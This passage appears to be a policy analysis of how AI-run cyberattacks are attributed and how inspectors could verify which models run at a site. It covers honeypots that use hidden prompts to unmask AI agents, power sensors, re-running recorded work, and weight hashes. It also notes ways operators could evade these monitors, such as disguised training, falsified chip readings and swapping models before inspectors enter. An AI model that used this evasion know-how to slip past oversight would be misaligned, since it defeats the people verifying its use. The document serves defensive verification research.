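In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) looked for this combination using decoys, computers set up to attract attackers. They placed decoys at 10 internet addresses and added hidden messages asking any AI agent to do something unusual. In their own tests, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read and type. Over about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents, or about one per million attempts. One of the eight responded so slowly that the researchers suspected it was a person.

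That count is a poor guide to how common AI attackers are now, because the decoys offered only one kind of remote login and the count ended in January 2025, when models were much weaker attackers.

Newer models are better at spotting and ignoring hidden messages, so *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tests decoys that offer what look like valuable passwords but first require the visitor to name its model and write an explanation of what it is doing. If the name looks false, software compares the writing with samples from known models. The decoys correctly identified which of 15 models was visiting about 90% of the time. Agents' writing still helped to identify the model when the researchers told them to give a false name. Separate tests, based on details such as how long a visitor waits for a slow reply, correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92%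 of runs.

The attackers in these experiments were the researchers' own agents, so accuracy on the open internet could be lower. The software also needs writing samples from a model to recognize that model's style, and a model its operator has retrained may be harder to match.

Even so, investigators could use a probable match to decide which developer to ask. The developer of a closed model can search its logs for the attack. If nothing in the logs matches, someone may be running a stolen copy, but a mistaken identification is more likely. Suppose decoys record 1,000 attacks by self-hosted open-weight models and one by a stolen closed model. If investigators wrongly attribute 5% of the open-weight attacks to closed models, they will have 50 false leads for every real one.

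### From an attack to a building

Identifying the open-weight model behind an attack doesn't reveal where it ran, because thousands of sites could be running the same weights. Investigators have to trace the attack back through the network, one machine at a time. The victim's logs usually contain the address of the last machine the attack passed through, which may be a rented server or another victim's computer. That machine's owner may have a record of the previous one. Each step can require a legal demand in a different country, and the records may no longer exist by the time it arrives.

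AI adds another step to tracing an attack, because the machine that carries out an agent's commands can be in a different building from the model. Investigators who seize that machine may find the agent's harness and a connection to another location, but no accelerators.

Attackers' mistakes can reveal which AI tools they used. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model and harness from files the attacker had accidentally exposed. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* mentions another in which Gambit Security gained access to an attacker's private servers and found the instructions given to Anthropic's coding agent. Files like these are better evidence of what software an attacker used than of where the accelerators are.

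Public accusations usually name only a group or a country. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the 2025 campaign. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack in the summer of 2026 and that investigators suspected attackers linked to China. Naming a country may be enough for a diplomatic protest or sanctions, but inspectors need to know which site to visit.

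Network records are more useful when an authority already suspects a site. If fuel records or a satellite image have drawn attention to a factory, its carrier's records might show connections to a machine used in an attack, at times that match the attack. But the factory's connection may serve hundreds of office computers, and one infected laptop could produce the same match. The match would justify a closer look at the site but would not prove that a model was running there.

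### Deployments that attack nobody

All of this evidence exists only if the deployment attacks someone. An idle server that stores a model's weights sends no traffic that would reveal them.

A model that searches software for flaws can work entirely on copies of the code, so its only network activity may be downloading that code, which programmers do all the time. If someone later uses one of the flaws in an attack, the victim can't tell from its logs whether a person or a model found the flaw, or where the search was run.

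Defenders also run cyber-capable models privately. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the July attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure, which also kept the attack data and login credentials from leaving its systems. Outsiders know about this deployment because Hugging Face chose to describe it.

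Such uses may be common. Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models, told ChinaTalk that defenders have been fixing tens of thousands of flaws with AI's help, while attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known flaws. An authority that sees no attacks from a site therefore can't treat this as evidence either that the site has no capable model or that the operator is waiting to use one.

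Government deployments can be just as hard for outsiders to see. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to provide AI models and related services on its classified systems, according to Just Security. Victims of an operation that used these models might find traces of it, but the records that could connect those traces to a site would be secret.

### Whether outsiders are losing sight of AI attacks

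*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that public visibility into AI attacks is fragile and likely to get worse. Much of the clearest evidence comes from the logs of companies that host AI models, which don't cover models that attackers run themselves. Investigations after an attack can fill some of the gap, but agents may become better at avoiding detection, and many investigations stop before establishing whether AI was involved. Victims also don't disclose most attacks. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

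Developments since the spring support part of this argument. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so attackers have less reason to rent a model from a company that might ban them. The NCSC already sees some attackers using cheap open models.

Hosting companies still catch many people. A public catalog of malware research lists 37 threat-group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Decoys have also improved greatly since the first study, and Hugging Face used AI both to detect its intruder and to reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days.

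The number of known AI attacks can rise while the share of attacks that are known falls. Suppose 80 of the 100 AI attacks in one year use rented models, and hosting companies notice half of those 80. The public could then learn of 40 attacks, or 40% of the total. If there are 400 attacks the next year, but only 160 use rented models and the companies again notice half, the public could learn of 80. That is twice as many attacks, but only 20% of the total.

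Visibility into AI attacks as a whole may be eroding, but nobody has the totals needed to check. Saxe told ChinaTalk that no part of the US government tracks all the signals of how adversaries use AI. The case for erosion is much stronger for operators with their own accelerators, because hosting companies never see their requests.

The essay proposes a public exchange in which AI companies, cloud platforms and others would combine their evidence. It could show that 30 separate incidents belonged to one campaign, which would replace part of what Anthropic could see in 2025. To help locate a building, the exchange would also need records from carriers and companies that rent out servers, and most of those records concern people who have done nothing wrong. Court orders limited to particular addresses and dates would expose far less than a permanent feed of everyone's traffic, but they would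 help only if the companies still had the records.

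## Verifying what runs inside a site once it is found

Inspectors who get inside a suspected site can count its AI accelerators with existing methods. Identifying the model they run is harder, because most of the technology for doing this without the operator's help is unfinished. Without records or testimony, inspectors may be unable to establish what the operator uses the model for. Small sites are the hardest to find but easier to inspect than a large campus, because a team can examine every machine.

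### Counting the chips

An inspector with access to the room can open the racks, read each accelerator's serial number and check it against the manufacturer's records. This settles whether the site has accelerators and how many are in that room. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates them "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

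A chip count can be out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Inspectors can also put seals on racks and doors, so that opening one visibly damages its seal. Cameras and seals can reveal that someone moved a server, but not that someone changed its software.

The site may also have accelerators in a room that nobody showed the inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, looks for hidden rooms and pipes by checking a building against its design, sometimes during construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker and four co-authors, suggests doing the same at data centers. The method suits new buildings best. At a refinery that has changed many times over the decades, the drawings may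 be wrong for innocent reasons, so it may be more practical to follow the power cables and cooling pipes, because the cable that supplies a GB300 rack is hard to disguise up close.

### What the chips are doing

A cooperative operator can give inspectors a login and show them which programs are running, but one who doesn't want to be caught could show them false information. Such an operator could also falsify a chip's built-in power and temperature readings, because software under the operator's control reports them. The external probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested avoids this problem. Training stood out from inference mostly because it includes a step that updates the model's weights. Disguising the training made it 28% to 69% slower. Inspectors using the probe would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

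*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. A sensor around the power cable of one H200 GPU recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software was trained on the current drawn during declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second readings that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

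These results are less encouraging for finding a cyber-capable deployment. Kimpson tested hidden training, and all the declared AI work came from one model about 17,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. The experiment didn't test replacing one kind of inference with another, as an operator would by declaring a customer-service model but running a hacking model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions, so a sensor might tell some models apart. It would have more trouble with a retrained copy of the declared model, because the two have the same architecture.

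A power meter can also limit how much undeclared work a chip could have done, although only loosely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* starts from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

On Nvidia's older A100 chip, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. Even if inspectors know that the declared work used 16-bit numbers and 42% of the chip's capacity, the power needed for that work could vary by 143 watts, and the overhead by another 41 watts. The inspectors can't rule out that these 184 watts went to hidden work. At the lowest energy per operation in the experiments, 184 watts could power 1.16 times the chip's maximum rate of 16-bit operations.

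That is an upper limit, and a real operator would probably achieve less. Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the limit to about 0.34, but only if the inspectors know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method lets them measure independently.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check an operator's records by running some of the recorded prompts through the declared model on their own machines and comparing the results with the recorded outputs. This comparison is difficult because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, as chips round numbers differently depending on how they group the calculations. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely next token.

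One method has the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers to choose each token. More than 98% of tokens then match, and only two or three alternatives are plausible for the rest. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost always detected that someone had replaced the model with a copy rounded to half a byte per parameter. Checking an answer is also often three to five times as fast as producing it, because the inspector's machine can process the whole text at once.

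Inspectors need the model's weights, prompts and outputs, which an operator may not want to hand over. A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, but generating one is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters.

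If 1% of an operator's records are false, checking 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the sample can't include work that the operator never recorded. Scher and Thiergart would therefore have the operator account for the chips' time and show that the declared work left too few hours for a violation.

Checking a server's records works better for large training runs than for cyberattacks. Suppose the records of a B300 server running Kimi K3 account for 90% of its time. In the remaining 10%, it could process about 420 million tokens a day, enough for four full attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. An unexplained gap of that size would hardly matter under a limit on training, but it could be enough for an intrusion.

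### Which model it is

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. In SHA-256, a common standard, the code is 64 characters long. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same code, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from their hash, so an operator can declare the hash without revealing the model. Hashing Kimi K3's 1,561 GB of weights would take about nine minutes at 3 GB a second.

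If a file on the site's disks has the same hash as a published model, the site holds that model. This doesn't prove that the accelerators are running it, because they work from a copy in their own memory. A mismatch is even less informative, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), rounding or encrypting the weights changes the hash. A list of hashes of dangerous models would therefore identify only unaltered copies.

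Inspectors who can read a model's weights can better identify altered copies by comparing the weights directly with those of known models. A lightly fine-tuned copy would probably still be very close to the original. An operator who had paid for the fine-tuning would have a commercial reason to refuse access to the weights.

Confidential Computing, a security feature of recent accelerators, could show whether the model running on a chip matches the file on disk. The hardware runs only a program that both sides have approved, then signs a statement of what it ran. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this to prove that the model an operator submits for testing is the one it deploys. AISI has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. However, neither Scher and Thiergart nor Baker and colleagues expect today's chips to withstand a determined government.

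### What the model can do

Testers who have a copy of the model might get a first measure of its cyber ability in a few days, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day to take over AISI's hardest simulated network. If the operator has altered the model, testers need either the altered weights or supervised use of the site's machines.

Testers also need the operator's harness and tools. A high score is strong evidence of ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

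### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers, each of which could ideally verify compliance on its own. They designed the layers for operations that use thousands of chips for months. The last column of the table shows how well each would work for a single server at a factory.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | One server at a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
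| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it runs | Basic versions exist, secure ones need more research | Might work on a suitable chip |
| Network taps | A device copies data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Hard, because the links are inside the server |
| Analog sensors | Power readings are compared with declared and re-run work | Sensors and analysis need more development | Hidden work could fit within the error |
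| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Usable now | Few people know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Usable now | Few people to question |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Already in use | Depends on having a lead |

Scher and Thiergart's catalog is longer, but they conclude that the vast majority of its methods need years of research. In November 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one promising device in under two years. The device is a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and checks the chip's work. Funders granted $4.1 million for research on such devices that year, according to Baker and colleagues. That sum is small compared with the cost of a single AI campus.

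Progress since then seems to have been slow. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on verification technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concluded on December 1 in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools still weren't ready to deploy.

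Some of these tools wouldn't help here even if they were ready. Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, for example 128. The limit would stop the group from joining a large training run but leave enough capacity for the text that inference produces. A cyber-capable deployment needs only inference, so the limit would mostly not affect it.

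Scher and Thiergart also point out that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology, and this is more practical at a small site. Inspectors with the legal authority to do so can copy and examine every disk in one server, but they can't do that for a gigawatt campus.

### Why cyber use is especially hard to verify

Inspectors who have counted the chips, identified the model and shown that it can take over a company network still don't know whether the operator has done anything wrong. The operator could be using the same model to write ordinary software and find flaws in it so that programmers can fix them.

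Defensive and offensive work also involve mostly the same steps. A security team may scan a network, find a weakness and break in to prove that the weakness is real. An intruder does the same things, but without the owner's permission and without helping to fix the problem afterwards. Neither difference shows up in the model's weights or the site's power readings.

The useful evidence is in task logs, network records, contracts with the owners of tested systems and reports of flaws to software makers. Even these can be ambiguous. If an operator hasn't reported a flaw, it may be saving the flaw for an attack, or its team may just not have finished checking it.

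A government could make verification easier by requiring operators of highly capable models to log the systems they target and to keep the owners' written permission with the log. Professional testers usually get written permission anyway, so the rule would add little work for them. An operator could falsify the log, but inspectors could compare it with the internet provider's records. The log would be less useful for a model that searches copies of software for flaws, because that work involves no outside target and usually needs no one's permission.

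An operator could also replace one model with another while inspectors are still signing in at the gate, because even a model as large as Kimi K3 can be ready to run in minutes.

### False accusations and clean inspections

A sensor's alarm doesn't prove a violation. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, an eight-chip server with a sensor on each chip would produce about 22 false alarms a day. A rate estimated from one alarm is very uncertain, but even a much lower rate would create a lot of work for inspectors.

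Kimpson suggests treating alarms as the IAEA treats anomalies, by asking questions before alleging a violation. Baker and colleagues propose a similar process, in which the inspecting side would ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, and only then call for a temporary shutdown or penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because someone can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. At a refinery, though, the same generators might also run safety equipment, so a mistaken shutdown could be dangerous as well as expensive.

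A clean inspection can also be misleading. Suppose an operator runs a prohibited model on 30 days of the year and inspectors make four surprise visits on random days. The chance that at least one visit falls on one of those days is 1 − (335/365)^4, or about 29%. It would be lower if the operator had enough warning to change the model.

A continuous monitor can fail without anyone noticing. In one of Kimpson's tests, the monitor learned what normal work looked like from recordings that left out idle time, but its alarm level was set using recordings that included it. It then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, yet seemed to be working because it raised no false alarms. Inspectors can catch this kind of failure by running some training themselves and checking that the monitor reacts. In such a check, the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of readings, while a working one flagged all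 of them.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspection

The closest precedents are in arms control. The IAEA tracks declared nuclear material and also uses inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) deals with factories that have legitimate uses, so it is the better model for AI sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the OPCW ranks chemicals by their potential for misuse, audits trade and factory records, and takes samples. Member states can also request a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The paper proposes adapting this system to computing.

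Inspection systems take a long time to build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. Governments also don't always use their right to inspect. No country requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in the first 25 years after it took effect in 1997.

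Like nuclear material, chips are physical objects that come from few producers and that inspectors can count. The comparison doesn't extend to the model itself. Uranium particles can stay on a surface for years, and chemical agents leave residues, but someone can copy a model's weights without using up any material and erase them without leaving anything for a swab to pick up.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, up to five days can pass between the notice of a challenge inspection and the inspectors' entry. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, which would stop an operator from driving away with a rack of accelerators but not from deleting a file.

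The test-ban talks of the early 1960s suggest one way to deal with a limit like this. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 the American and Soviet dispute over a full ban had come down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The United States asked for seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly cover large sites and leave out single servers, but it would then exclude many of the deployments that matter for cyberattacks.

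### Who may enter

When the site is in their own country, inspectors can ask for the owner's consent, and a lawful operator may agree in order to clear up a suspicion. If the owner refuses, investigators in the United States need probable cause to get a criminal search warrant. Running a downloaded model on private computers is usually lawful, so a satellite image of new chillers wouldn't be enough, but records connecting the site to a particular intrusion might be. A warrant can let investigators seize the machines or copy their data, which would give them more evidence than most treaty inspections could.

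Regulators can inspect a site without suspecting a crime, but only if a law authorizes the inspection. Workplace safety is a useful model. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses entry, but that they can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. No comparable federal inspection law appears to exist for private AI computing. Congress could write one for sites above a certain number of accelerators, with visits assigned at random so that an inspection wouldn't imply suspicion.

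A treaty could give inspectors the right to enter a foreign site. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that includes challenge inspections and gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips. But each country's own law would still apply. When the US Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, it required a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner refused consent, so even a treaty might not get inspectors into an American factory on suspicion alone.

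Without a treaty, a government can ask the host country for permission to inspect the site or rely on its own intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA itself has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Export controls also provide some leverage. Under a policy announced in October 2022, the US can put a foreign buyer on a trade blacklist if the buyer's government keeps blocking checks on how the buyer uses American technology. That threat matters only to buyers who want more American products. A refusal is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a country may have many reasons to keep foreign officials out of its factories.

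### Trade secrets and the risk of letting inspectors in

In the 1990s, lobbying by the American drug industry, which feared losing trade secrets, helped block a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The owner of an AI site could raise a similar objection to protect its model weights, its prompts and the industrial data the model processes. Inspection also carries a security risk, because an inspector who copies a powerful closed model could leak it or pass it to another government.

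The sensors can also be a security risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover models' weights and even users' text. An owner would have good reason to ask how fast a sensor takes readings, where the readings go and who can see them.

Most proposed verification methods let a lot of information into a secure place and very little out. Baker and colleagues suggest a small group of computers that both sides inspect and guard. The operator would load the model and its records, the inspectors would load their tests, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" would leave. They also suggest using AI agents as auditors, because the inspectors could erase the agents' memory afterwards. Most of this still has to be built, and the operator would have to trust that the tests weren't designed to extract secrets.

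Inspectors could use a simpler version for a single server in their own country. They could disconnect it from the network and run their tests in a locked room at the site, with the owner's staff watching, then take away only the results and the hashes. If the site runs an unaltered open-weight model, the weights aren't secret and the inspectors need to protect only the prompts and logs. But those records would show what the operator used the model for, so the owner and the inspectors would still have to agree on who could read them.
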